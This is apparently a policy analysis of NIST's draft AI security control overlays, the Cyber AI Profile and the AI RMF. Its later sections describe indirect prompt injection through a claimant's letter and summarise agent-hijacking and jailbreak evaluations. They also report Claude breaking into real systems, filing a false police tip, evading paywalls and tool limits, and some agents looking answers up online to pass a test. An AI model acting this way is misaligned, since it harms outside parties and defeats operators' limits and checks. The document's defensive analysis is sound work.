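2. Assess the cybersecurity risks of using AI in it.
3. Choose controls to manage those risks, and tailor them.
4. Compare them with the controls the organisation already has, and identify the gaps.

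*Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) shows how this might work for model poisoning, with an example that lists 11 possible controls and enhancements and leaves room for more. AC-06 limits who can reach the model, CM-03 governs changes to it, SC-28 protects the stored copy, SI-07 checks it for tampering, and SR-03 covers suppliers. Defending against this one attack takes many controls because an attacker may get to a model through a stolen password, an altered file or a dishonest supplier.

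For the outline, NIST reduced the work to mapping the attacks in AI 100-2 to controls, identifying which of those controls are in the moderate baseline, and tailoring controls to the use case. If AI changes how an organisation should apply a baseline control, NIST can keep that control in the overlay and explain the difference.

NIST can tailor a control by rewriting its requirement, suggesting a value for an organization-defined parameter, or adding to the discussion, the explanatory text that accompanies each control in SP 800-53. It also marks the stages of a model's life when the control applies (training, deployment or maintenance), or marks it "continuous" if it applies throughout. For example, it assigns SC-07(10), on preventing data from leaving a system, to deployment and maintenance. NIST reasons that leaks may do less harm during training because ordinary IT measures may prevent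 them.

Parts of the method are still missing. The slides describe the risk assessment as "notional", and the outline doesn't estimate how likely each attack is or how much harm it would do. The slides also mark the fourth step, finding the gaps, as "TBD". Readers can therefore see which attacks NIST has linked to a control, but they often have to guess why NIST made the link.

### One control in full: RA-05

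RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning, requires an organisation to scan its systems and applications for known flaws. It has to do so at a frequency it chooses, and again when someone reports a new flaw that could affect the system. It must then analyse the results and fix genuine flaws within a time limit that it also sets. The outline's entry for predictive AI looks like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
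|---|---|
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes |
| Life-cycle stage | Continuous |
| Assumption | The organisation can build on its existing scanning processes and tools |
| Scanning frequency | At deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals the organisation sets from its risk assessment |
| Added discussion | Consider how to extend scanning to machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries that change often, changing computing resources and model files |
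| Attacks | NISTAML.024 (targeted poisoning) and NISTAML.026 (model poisoning) |

The pipeline is the chain of software that prepares data and trains the model. If the water company already scans its office computers every month, it would add its training libraries, the programs that collect sensor readings, and the model files to those scans. This could help prevent model poisoning, because a flaw in one of those libraries might let an intruder replace the model.

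The suggested frequency is useful because it ties scans to events that could introduce new flaws, but the organisation still has to choose the regular interval and decide what counts as a significant change. Suppose the water company retrains its model every week. Retraining changes the model's parameters but usually not the software around it, so a scan after each round would probably find little. The company could reasonably limit the extra scans to changes in the software or the model's design, but it would have to write that rule itself. NIST also doesn't suggest a time limit for fixing the flaws that scans find.

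The link to targeted poisoning is weaker. A vulnerability scanner compares software with a list of known flaws, so it would not detect a false repair record or a faked vibration signal. It helps only if the attacker needs a software flaw to reach the training data. Vassilev and colleagues consider targeted poisoning very hard to defend against and suggest access controls, checks on the data, and records of its origin. NIST proposes to add two controls later that are closer to that advice: SI-10(05), on accepting input only from trusted sources, and SR-04, on provenance.

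### The 11 examples

Five of the 11 examples, including RA-05, are already in the moderate baseline. The table gives the main advice for each example and the attacks that NIST cites.

| Control or enhancement | In moderate baseline? | Main advice for predictive AI | Attacks cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-06, Least Privilege | Yes | Limit the access of people, services and models; consider separate identities for training and prediction | Data and model poisoning |
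| CM-02, Baseline Configuration | Yes | Include the model, its software and its data pipeline in configuration records | Targeted and model poisoning |
| CM-04, Impact Analyses | Yes | Check how even minor changes affect the model's behaviour | Evasion |
| RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | Yes | Extend scanning to AI components | Targeted and model poisoning |
| SI-04(02), Automated Real-Time Analysis | Yes | Monitor training data and use of the model for signs of attack | Model extraction |
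| SA-11(02), Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses | No | Keep track of threats to the model, data and tools | Data poisoning, evasion, supply chain attacks |
| SA-15(01), Quality Metrics | No | Set standards for training data and algorithms, and test the model against them | Evasion |
| SA-15(08), Reuse of Threat and Vulnerability Information | No | Apply lessons from earlier AI systems | Evasion |
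| SC-05(03), Denial-of-Service Detection and Monitoring | No | Watch for abnormal queries and runaway retraining | Model extraction |
| SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration | No | Test whether outsiders can extract information about the model or its data | Model extraction and other privacy attacks |
| SI-03(08), Detect Unauthorized Commands | No | Check incoming data for hidden commands | Model poisoning |

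Together these entries cite 10 of the 15 specific attacks on predictive AI. The five they leave out include two kinds of backdoor and the energy-latency attack. Some gaps are expected because the entries are a sample, and NIST may fill them when it works through more controls.

Some of the existing links are harder to understand. SC-05(03) covers denial of service, but NIST links it to model extraction instead of the energy-latency attack, which seems the obvious match. Under SI-04(02), NIST discusses detecting poisoning, evasion and extraction but cites only the number for extraction, so an engineer who searched the overlay for evasion would miss this advice on monitoring. The text added to CM-04 is mainly about a configuration change that accidentally makes a model biased or less accurate, which requires no attacker, but the number beside it is for evasion.

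NIST can easily correct these entries, and it should, because readers mainly use the numbers to get from a threat to a safeguard. The index behind the numbers also needs a correction. Since June 2025, the publication page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on page x, where the list of attacks on predictive AI begins.

Evasion also shows the limits of what the controls can do. Four of the 11 entries cite it, and they tell organisations to analyse changes, model threats, set quality standards and learn from earlier systems. None recommends a particular technical defence. Vassilev and colleagues describe three that have held up relatively well:

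- Adversarial training adds altered inputs, correctly labelled, to the training data.
- Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most likely prediction.
- Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter the result.

All three trade some predictive accuracy for resistance to attacks, and they require extra computation. Many other defences have failed, including 13 that researchers defeated in one study. NIST may be wise not to require a particular technique for every predictive model. The water company could still use SA-15(01) to set its own standard, such as a minimum score on tests with altered sensor readings.

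### How much would the overlay demand?

NIST adds discussion to all 11 entries, suggests a value for one parameter and changes no requirement. In SP 800-53, the discussion explains a control without adding to what it requires. An organisation with the moderate baseline would therefore keep the same formal requirements for AC-06, CM-02, CM-04 and SI-04(02), but would have new scanning times for RA-05.

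The six enhancements outside the baseline add to it, even though their wording is unchanged. Three of them, from the SA family, concern developers' work. NIST assumes that threat modelling methods will be the same whether the organisation builds a model or buys it. But if the water company rents its model from a cloud provider, it may not be able to see the provider's analysis unless the contract gives it that right.

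NIST has a good reason to leave most requirements unchanged. Pillitteri and Vassilev argue that the controls for AI will largely resemble those for other software, and that many organisations may already use them. If the wording stays the same, assessors can keep using SP 800-53A, NIST's guide to testing the controls. Keeping the wording works well for AC-06, the least privilege control, because least privilege means much the same for a training pipeline as for an employee.

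This approach works less well when the new advice goes beyond the control. SI-03(08) covers the detection of unauthorised operating system commands. In the discussion, NIST extends it to commands hidden in data that someone submits to a model, and compares them to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a website runs as a database command. A company could meet the original requirement without inspecting the sensor data it feeds to a model.

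SA-15(01) raises a similar problem. NIST writes in the discussion that organisations are not expected to deploy a model that fails their quality metrics. This is one of the firmest statements in the outline, but an assessor could enforce it more easily if it were in the requirement. NIST could still move it there, since the template allows such changes.

NIST lists 48 more controls and enhancements for possible inclusion in the full overlay, which would bring the total to 59. Roughly 30 of the 48 are outside the moderate security baseline in SP 800-53B, though a few of those are in the separate privacy baseline. If NIST kept them all, an organisation using the moderate baseline, which has 287 items, would have about an eighth more to implement.

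The extra items vary greatly in difficulty. Many organisations already do some form of input validation (SI-10). Differential privacy, SI-19(06), limits what anyone can learn about a single record by adding carefully measured noise, but it can make a model less accurate. Formal Correspondence, SA-17(03), involves proving that a system's specification is consistent with its security policy, which few suppliers of maintenance software are likely to attempt. NIST also proposes automatic voltage controls, PE-09(02), but doesn't explain how they relate to attacks on predictive AI.

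At the workshop, NIST asked whether the list was too long or too short, and whether there was a "magic number" of controls beyond which an overlay becomes overwhelming. The number of controls would be a poor measure of the work involved, because extending an existing log review to one more system takes far less effort than producing a formal proof. NIST could make the list more manageable by separating the controls every predictive system needs from those that only particularly sensitive systems need.

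### Testing the moderate-baseline assumption

As a starting point, NIST assumes that the AI system has a moderate impact level under FIPS 199 and that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline. Pillitteri and Vassilev had assumed only that the organisation had a security programme, with controls and a way to assess them. NIST named the baseline in January 2026 but said in a footnote that it would revisit the choice, and it has invited alternatives.

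The assumption keeps the overlay short, since NIST does not have to repeat the whole baseline before addressing AI. It also suits a federal agency with a moderate-impact system, which has to start from that baseline anyway.

The overlay suits other systems less well. If a wrong prediction could cut off water to a hospital, the maintenance model might be high-impact. The water company could then apply the overlay to the high baseline fairly easily, because that baseline includes the moderate controls. Applying it to a low-impact system is harder, because the smaller baseline leaves out AC-06 and many other safeguards that NIST assumes are already in place. A private company may have no NIST baseline, particularly if it built its security programme around CSF 2.0 or an international standard.

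Even an organisation that has the baseline may not have applied it to its AI. Pillitteri and Vassilev note in their example of a gap analysis that organisations do not apply every control to every part of a system. The water company might have excellent controls on its office network that do not cover the separate server at the plant where a contractor runs the maintenance model. NIST evidently recognises the problem, as five of its 11 examples explain how to extend baseline controls to AI. The comparison in step four should reveal such gaps, but NIST has not yet explained how to do it.

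NIST says the overlay may include an enhancement without its base control, on the assumption that the organisation already has that control. This is reasonable for the six enhancements among the 11 examples that are outside the moderate baseline, because their base controls are in it, but it fails for SA-17(03), because SA-17 is only in the high baseline.

A better approach would be for NIST to name the specific controls that each overlay entry depends on. The template already has a line for assumptions where these could go, but most entries use it for general remarks, such as that monitoring tools are in place. The water company could then check a short list against its own safeguards, whatever catalog they came from, and confirm that those safeguards cover the server that hosts the model. This would take NIST more work than a blanket assumption, but it would supply part of the missing gap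 analysis.

### No public draft yet

NIST first hoped to issue a public draft of one overlay early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it set a later target of April through June 2026 for IR 8605 and IR 8605A. It planned to release drafts of the other volumes through 2026 and 2027 and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

Neither draft appears to have come out. In early December 2026, NIST's project page still listed the January outline as the latest text, five months after the target date. NIST has not announced a decision on the moderate baseline there either.

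NIST has begun to replace the taxonomy on which the overlays depend. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), the draft replacement, is open for comment until December 18 and will carry a new number, SP 2400-102. If the final version changes the identifiers for attacks on predictive AI, NIST will have to update the references in IR 8605A, and anyone who has copied them from the outline will have to update their copies.

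The new edition focuses on attacks against agents and gives them a separate index, according to NIST (2026). It should therefore be most useful for IR 8605D, the overlay on agents, which NIST plans to release last.

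## Can controls written for ordinary software secure language models and agents?

The controls in SP 800-53 can protect most of what surrounds a language model, including its files, its servers and the accounts with access to it. They are much weaker when security depends on the model distinguishing genuine instructions from planted ones. Developers cannot yet guarantee that a model will do this, so an organisation has to use its controls mainly to limit the damage when the model fails.

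### Where NIST and its critics disagree

NIST wants to keep the existing controls and explain what AI changes. At the January 2026 workshop, NIST reported that heads of security were already busy with current operations, and that the cybersecurity community did not want it to "reinvent the wheel". Its standard example is model weights, which it says an organisation can encrypt like any other stored data.

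Some commenters on the draft Cyber AI Profile think this understates the problem. According to NIST, they thought that weight theft, prompt attacks, training data and the way language models respond dynamically to whatever they read all raised concerns that went beyond standard controls.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The critics did not propose discarding encryption or access control. NIST's own agent specialists, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models, partly agree with the critics. The specialists told the same workshop that some threats to agents overlap with threats to other software, while others come from connecting a model's output to software tools. How much the existing controls cover depends on what an organisation is trying to protect.

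### Model weights

NIST's comparison works well for weights in storage. An organisation can encrypt the file (SC-28(01)), limit who can open it (AC-06) and watch for attempts to move it out of the network (SC-07(10)). The main difference is that a theft would be worse, because a company cannot disable stolen weights the way it can a stolen password. The thief can run the model privately, strip out its safeguards or study it for weaknesses.

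Encryption stops protecting a model's weights once the model is running, because the computer normally has to decrypt the weights to use them. An intruder who controls that computer may be able to copy them from its memory. Some processors can keep data encrypted in memory too, though this adds cost and complexity. Databases have the same weakness while in use, so the problem is not unique to AI.

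The large size of a model's weights helps defenders. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. If its owner limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than two days to copy it. The same limit would barely affect a service that sends out short text answers. Limiting traffic is an ordinary exfiltration control, and it may work better for weights than for a customer list, which a thief could copy in seconds.

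Model extraction is harder to stop because the attacker trains an imitation on the model's answers and never touches the model file. Encryption and passwords don't help if the attacker is a paying customer. The owner can limit queries and look for unusual patterns, as NIST suggests in its outline for predictive AI, but a patient attacker can spread the queries over many accounts. The copy is usually imperfect, but the owner can't prevent it completely without also refusing to answer real customers.

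Many organisations will never have to keep model weights secret themselves. If the benefits office rents a model, the provider holds the weights, and the office relies on the contract to protect them. If the office downloads a model whose weights are already public, its concern is integrity, and it can use SI-07 to check that nobody has altered the file since the developer released it.

### Prompt injection

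Suppose the benefits office adds an assistant that runs on a language model. The assistant reads claimants' letters, looks up their records, drafts replies and sends email. Someone submits a letter containing an instruction to send other people's records to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the attacker has carried out a prompt injection. Specialists call this kind indirect because the attacker plants the instruction in material the model will read, rather than giving it to the model directly. CAISI also calls it agent hijacking.

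Ordinary software has a similar problem in SQL injection, but programmers know how to prevent it. They send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database treats the text as data whatever it contains. SP 800-53 covers this technique in SI-10(06), Injection Prevention. Under the base control, SI-10, an organisation checks that inputs have the expected format, for example that a claim number contains only digits and has the right length.

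Unlike a database, a language model has no enforced separation between commands and data. It receives the office's standing instructions, a caseworker's request and a claimant's letter as one sequence of text, and it bases its response on the whole sequence. Developers label the parts and train the model to give some of them more authority, but the model learns this only as a tendency.

Checking the format of a letter doesn't help much either. A malicious sentence can be grammatical, polite and of normal length. Filters can look for suspicious phrases, but attackers can reword them, and honest letters contain instructions too. A claimant might reasonably write, "Please send my file to my solicitor." The assistant has to decide whether to act on that request, and it can't do so by checking characters or length.

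One idea raised at NIST's online sessions in 2025 was to put security controls in the prompts themselves. For example, the office could tell its assistant to ignore any instructions in letters. This may reduce the number of successful attacks, but the warning is only more text in the same sequence as the letters, so the office should not treat it as equivalent to an access control.

A benefits office can rely more on restrictions outside the model. For example, it can apply AC-04 (Information Flow Enforcement) by having its email server block claims data from going to unapproved addresses, which works even if the assistant has been manipulated. SI-10(05), the trusted-sources control that NIST has proposed for its predictive AI overlay, could suit an agent that reads only internal manuals, but a benefits office has to accept letters from the public.

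### How often does hijacking work?

To test for hijacking, researchers give an agent a normal task, plant a malicious instruction in something it will read, and see which one it follows. In early work on the method, NIST used AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments from ETH Zurich that includes a bank and a travel service.

In September 2025, CAISI released an evaluation that applied this kind of test to models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks covering several subjects, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those running on the American frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware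 and gave away login details.

CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which the user, rather than a third party, tries to make a model break its own rules. When testers used one common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The hijacking figure shows that the choice of model can matter a great deal, but a ratio is a poor measure of the remaining risk. Rates of 12% and 1% would give the same ratio as 60% and 5%, and an office might accept a 1% rate but not a 5% one. The evaluation also had a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for assessments of Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof of American dominance. Newer models have since overtaken the seven in the evaluation. CAISI later published an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

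A later study used human attackers, who can adapt when a method fails. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition to hijack 13 frontier models in several roles, including writing code and operating a computer. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts. They hijacked every model at least once, according to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. CAISI published it after analysing the data with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies.

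One success is a low bar when each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average. An organisation that blocks repeated attempts would be safer than this result implies. Other findings give it less comfort:

- Some attacks worked across many models and tasks, possibly because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions.
- Attacks that beat the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the less resistant ones. The reverse was not true.
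- Models differed sharply in how often they gave way, and the more capable ones were not consistently safer.

An attacker could therefore develop an attack on a resistant model elsewhere and use it once against the benefits office, so limits on repeated attempts would not catch it. The office also cannot assume that buying the most capable model will solve the problem.

The competition measured how well models resisted attacks with whatever defences their developers had trained into them. It did not show how much protection an office would gain by adding filters, approval steps and narrow permissions around a model. That evidence matters most for COSAiS, because SP 800-53 mainly governs those surrounding safeguards.

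Some weaknesses in agents are much easier to fix than prompt injection, for which no general fix exists. NIST said in January that CAISI had reported security flaws to three leading American AI companies, after fully working out how an attacker could exploit them. One series of flaws could have compromised ChatGPT's agent mode. The companies fixed every reported flaw, as a software company normally would.

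### What least privilege, identity and logs can limit

Some hijacking attempts will succeed, and the harm they do depends largely on the agent's permissions. If the benefits assistant can open only the claim it is working on, a hijacker can make it leak only one person's file, but if it uses a caseworker's account, it may be able to leak thousands. AC-06 applies to agents almost unchanged because it already covers programs that act for users.

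Least privilege cannot stop an agent from misusing access that it needs. The assistant has to read a claimant's medical details and write to people outside the office, and those two permissions are enough for a leak. CAISI's workshop slides cited a rule of thumb from Meta, the "Agents Rule of Two", which addresses this kind of combination. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of the following in one session:

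- exposure to text from untrusted sources;
- access to private data or sensitive systems;
- the ability to change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should have a person supervising it. The assistant has all three, so the office could let it draft emails and have a caseworker send them. The caseworker's review would stop an obvious leak but use up some of the time the assistant saves. A caseworker who approves 200 drafts a day may stop reading them closely.

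Catalog controls generally deal with one permission at a time, so an assessor could approve each of the assistant's permissions without noticing what they allow together. NIST could use the agent overlay to explain how to judge permissions in combination, which would be more useful than adding another list of controls.

Giving the assistant its own identity, as the draft Profile advises, lets the office see what the assistant did and cut off its access without locking out a caseworker. IA-09 covers identification and authentication for software services. But an identity only confirms which agent made a request, not whether the request originated with a caseworker or with a line hidden in a letter. When one agent passes work to another, the second can correctly verify the first's identity and still carry out an attacker's instruction.

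Logs can help answer that question later if they record what the agent read as well as what it did. Such logs would contain claimants' letters and medical details, so the office would have to protect them too. Somebody also has to review the logs, which is difficult when there are many.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had records of Claude breaking into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, but nobody looked at the right ones in time to stop the break-ins. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases and found three. The search missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, which Anthropic identified in August, and these contained a fourth case from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search that followed, covering about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage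 selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four cases and no others as serious.

### When an agent oversteps without an attacker

Because NIST's overlays start from known attacks, they can miss an agent that exceeds its instructions when nobody has tampered with it.

Those four cases come close to this. Anthropic had told Claude that it was attacking a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude continued the exercise and broke into other organisations' systems. In a follow-up test, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but continued the attack. No outsider had hijacked the model, although its task was to carry out an attack.

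Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes less serious behaviour in a wider range of work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted invented information through a Philadelphia police tip form on a real website, got round restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to avoid limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the other websites belonged to federal, state or local government. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

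Anthropic did not report how many cases it found or how many transcripts it reviewed, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. The report therefore shows that this behaviour happens but gives no rate for organisations to use in a risk assessment.

Existing controls could still have prevented or limited much of it:

| What Claude did | Controls for the agent's operator | Controls for the website's owner |
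|---|---|---|
| Ran commands on a server through a software flaw | SC-07(05): allow connections only to approved addresses | RA-05 and SI-02: find and fix the flaw |
| Submitted a sensitive form | AC-06: let the agent read pages but not submit forms | SI-10 helps little if the false details look plausible |
| Reached data that required a token or fee | SC-07(05), unless the site is on the approved list | AC-03: check every request for permission or payment |
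| Used link shorteners to avoid a tool's limits | AC-04: check where a link finally leads | None needed |

These controls work whatever the reason for the agent's action. If a tool cannot submit forms, the agent cannot use it to submit one, whether an attacker told it to or the model decided that a form would help it finish a task. But some agents need the access that these controls remove. Anthropic gave Claude internet access in some of these tests to see how it handled real tasks, and a short list of approved websites would have made those tests less realistic.

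Another option is to check each action as the agent attempts it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In SP 800-53, this would fall under system monitoring (SI-04) and incident handling (IR-04). Anthropic said in October that its new tooling blocked every case in that month's report. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result gives limited assurance about new ones. The company has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that the tooling is reliable.

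Most of the controls in the table are already in the moderate baseline, which NIST assumes an organisation has, so the overlay method falls short mainly in its advice and testing. For example, NIST's draft entry for AC-06 cites only data and model poisoning. An engineer could follow it, protect the training data, and still leave an agent free to fill in forms on public websites. An agent could also pass every hijacking test and then overstep on an ordinary task, because those tests only check how it responds to an attacker.

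The overlays also focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. In the October cases, the main harm was to outsiders, such as the police force that received a false tip. An operator that looked only for damage to its own data might conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

SP 800-53 does not require either limit. The catalog covers human error and structural failure as well as hostile attacks, and lists other organisations among those it is meant to protect. NIST could keep its method and add a few situations with no attacker to the agent overlay, such as an agent reaching a paywall or a locked page during a task. The overlay could then suggest which actions to block, which to send to a person for approval, and how to test both.

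CAISI already has evidence that would help, because it found agents cheating in its own evaluations, including on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity exercises. In three instances, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved an exercise by finding the answer online, and OpenAI's o3 did so once. None of the other models CAISI checked did this. Looking up an answer is harmless compared with breaking into a server, but in both cases an agent reached its goal in a way its operators had not intended.

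### CAISI's request for information on agents

On January 8, 2026, CAISI published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, with replies due March 9. CAISI asked which threats are unique to agents, how developers can make agents safer, where existing cybersecurity methods fall short, how to measure an agent's security, and how to restrict and monitor a deployed agent's access.

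CAISI's request covers more than the list of attacks behind the overlays. According to NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* (2026), it includes models that pursue misaligned objectives, besides hijacking and backdoors. Such objectives differ from what the developer or user intended, so they can cause harm without any attacker.

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) counts more than 80 substantive comments. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a joint response from two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, described how companies are using agents, including in cybersecurity.

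NIST published its account of the replies in May 2026 as *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that security worries are holding back their use. They also broadly agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

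That consensus supports both NIST's decision to build on SP 800-53 and the critics' complaint that "standard practices" are not enough. It is less useful for deciding how to adapt a particular control. For instance, respondents could all favour adapting least privilege and still disagree about whether an agent may send an email without a person's approval.

NIST has also started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. The law firm Pillsbury sees it as part of growing federal interest in security controls for agents, identity management, and getting agents from different companies to work together. NIST invited comments and held listening sessions in the spring, around the time of its May session on agents in the Cyber AI Profile. It published the draft replacement for its attack taxonomy later in the year.

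Until NIST publishes its overlay for agents, the benefits office would have to decide for itself which of its assistant's actions need a person's approval, and test whether its safeguards still work when the model makes the wrong choice.

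## How do the security documents connect to the AI RMF and its profiles?

NIST treats security as one part of AI trustworthiness, so readers of the AI RMF have to consult the Cybersecurity Framework or SP 800-53 to learn how to protect a system. The security drafts mention the AI RMF, but neither the Cyber AI Profile nor the overlay outline maps its contents to the AI RMF's subcategories. An organisation that uses the AI RMF alongside these drafts has to do that mapping itself, and NIST is currently rewriting the AI RMF.

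### The links in the texts

The AI RMF does not explain how to secure a system. It refers readers to the CSF and the older RMF, which the draft Cyber AI Profile (Megas et al.) describes as "some of the available tools" for doing so.

An appendix to the AI RMF adds NIST's Privacy Framework and Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) to the list. NIST warned there in January 2023 that existing guidance did not comprehensively address evasion, model extraction and other attacks on machine learning. COSAiS, which starts from those same attacks, belatedly responds to that gap.

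The draft Cyber AI Profile refers to the AI RMF in several places. One footnote quotes the AI RMF's description of an AI system, although the draft does not adopt it as a definition. A box on COSAiS lists "support the adoption" of the AI RMF as one purpose of the overlays, though they can support it mainly for security, not the other trustworthiness characteristics. In footnote 5, NIST promises to include the AI RMF, now under revision, in a future version of the Profile.

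Megas and colleagues also state that "[c]onsiderations beyond cybersecurity are outside the scope" of the Profile, though some of their advice comes close to that limit. Under ID.IM-01, on learning from evaluations, they tell organisations to consider what biases the test data may contain, and warn that accuracy alone often gives a poor picture of a model's performance. Under GV.OC-04, they want users to know a system's intended use, its limitations and what to do when it makes a mistake. The same advice could appear in an AI RMF document, but in the Profile it serves a security programme, and nothing in these rows would lead the office to compare results for older and younger claimants.

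The draft Cyber AI Profile takes its whole structure from the CSF and leaves the AI RMF's subcategories for later, so National Law Review overstated the connection when it described the draft as a synthesis of CSF 2.0 and the AI RMF.

The attack taxonomy, AI 100-2, is a less visible link between the two groups of documents. It is the source of the attacks in COSAiS, and NIST published it in the "Trustworthy and Responsible AI" series, which also contains the Generative AI Profile. That profile links to the taxonomy's 2023 edition. The two groups therefore already share some vocabulary for attacks, though they have no common table of outcomes.

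### An AI RMF profile beside a CSF profile

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (NIST, 2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile or NIST AI 600-1, applies the AI RMF to systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST calls it a cross-sectoral profile because many industries use the technology. The Cyber AI Profile is also cross-sectoral but is structured differently.

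| | Cyber AI Profile | Generative AI Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | An organisation's cybersecurity programme | A model, a system, a particular use, or the wider ecosystem, at each stage of the AI life cycle |
| Intended users | Cybersecurity and AI staff in any organisation, even one with no AI of its own | People who design, develop, deploy, evaluate, buy or oversee generative AI |
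| Kind of harm | Attacks, and failures of AI tools used for defence | Harm to people, organisations, society or the environment, with or without an attacker |
| Form of advice | Considerations under all 106 CSF outcomes, with proposed priorities | About 200 suggested actions under some of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories, each labelled with the risks it addresses |

The difference in the unit of analysis affects the work most. The benefits office would normally have one cybersecurity programme, and could record its goals for the claim sorter, the letter-reading assistant and its email server in a single Target Profile. Under the AI RMF, it would set up Govern once for the whole organisation, but could then carry out Map, Measure and Manage separately for the sorter and the assistant, because they affect different people in different ways. It would leave out the email server unless one of the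 AI systems depended on it.

The Generative AI Profile is also narrower than its title suggests. The public working group behind it concentrated on governance, testing before deployment, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (records of where content came from and who changed it). NIST left out subcategories outside those subjects, which it said it might add later, and speculative risks from more advanced future systems. A security action may therefore be missing only because the group did not get to it.

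### Twelve risks, one of them security

The Generative AI Profile is organised around 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

| Risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | People get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | A model confidently presents false content |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | A model produces threats, incitement or advice on self-harm |
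| Data privacy | A model leaks personal data, or infers it from scattered information |
| Environmental impacts | Training and running models uses a great deal of energy |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | A model works worse for some groups, or its outputs become too uniform |
| Human-AI configuration | People rely on a system too much, avoid it without good reason, or become emotionally attached to it |
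| Information integrity | False or misleading content spreads on a large scale |
| Information security | Attackers use AI to break into systems, or attack the AI itself |
| Intellectual property | A model reproduces protected work or reveals trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | People create abusive sexual images, including of children |
| Value chain and component integration | An organisation builds on data, models or software that nobody has properly checked |

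The information security risk in the Generative AI Profile has two parts, which correspond to two of the Cyber AI Profile's Focus Areas. Attackers' use of AI falls under Thwart, and attacks on AI, such as prompt injection and data poisoning, fall under Secure. Defend has no counterpart in this risk because the Generative AI Profile lists harms, while Defend is partly about benefits. NIST wrote in 2024 that conventional cybersecurity practices "may need to adapt or evolve" to protect generative AI, and respondents told CAISI something similar about agents two years later.

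Security also matters for some of the other 11 risks. NIST links each risk to the trustworthiness characteristics it threatens, and "secure and resilient" appears under four: information security, data privacy, dangerous content, and the value chain. By comparison, "safe" appears under ten. Good security controls could help with about a third of the 12 risks, though they would rarely be enough. For example, encrypting the benefits office's files can keep a thief from reading them, but a model could still correctly guess a claimant's illness from details the office was allowed to give it.

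### Following an action to a control

The Generative AI Profile's security actions include AI red-teaming (MS-2.7-007), in which testers act like attackers or troublesome users to find a system's weaknesses. This action falls under the AI RMF's MEASURE 2.7, which covers evaluating security and resilience. It has matches in the security documents, but the ones below are based on the wording of the texts and are not an official NIST mapping.

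| Step | Source | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| MS-2.7-007 | Generative AI Profile | Tests whether people can use the model to attack others, and whether it resists prompt injection, poisoning, extraction and similar attacks |
| ID.IM-02 | CSF 2.0 and Cyber AI Profile | Identifies improvements from security tests, including AI red-teaming and joint tests with suppliers |
| CA-08, Penetration Testing | SP 800-53 | Tests chosen systems by trying to break into them, at a frequency it sets |

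Finding the control takes some judgment even after the first match. The ID.IM-02 row lists 40 SP 800-53 controls, and 20 of them are the policy controls that open each of the catalog's 20 families. CA-08 is the closest to red-teaming, and one of its enhancements, CA-08(02), covers red-team exercises. But SP 800-53B includes CA-08 only in the high baseline and doesn't include the enhancement in any baseline. If the benefits office rated its assistant moderate and followed that baseline exactly, no control would require it to run this kind of test.

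Unlike the action, the control requires the office to choose which systems to test and how often, and an assessor can check whether it did. The Generative AI Profile has no mechanism for requiring or checking these choices.

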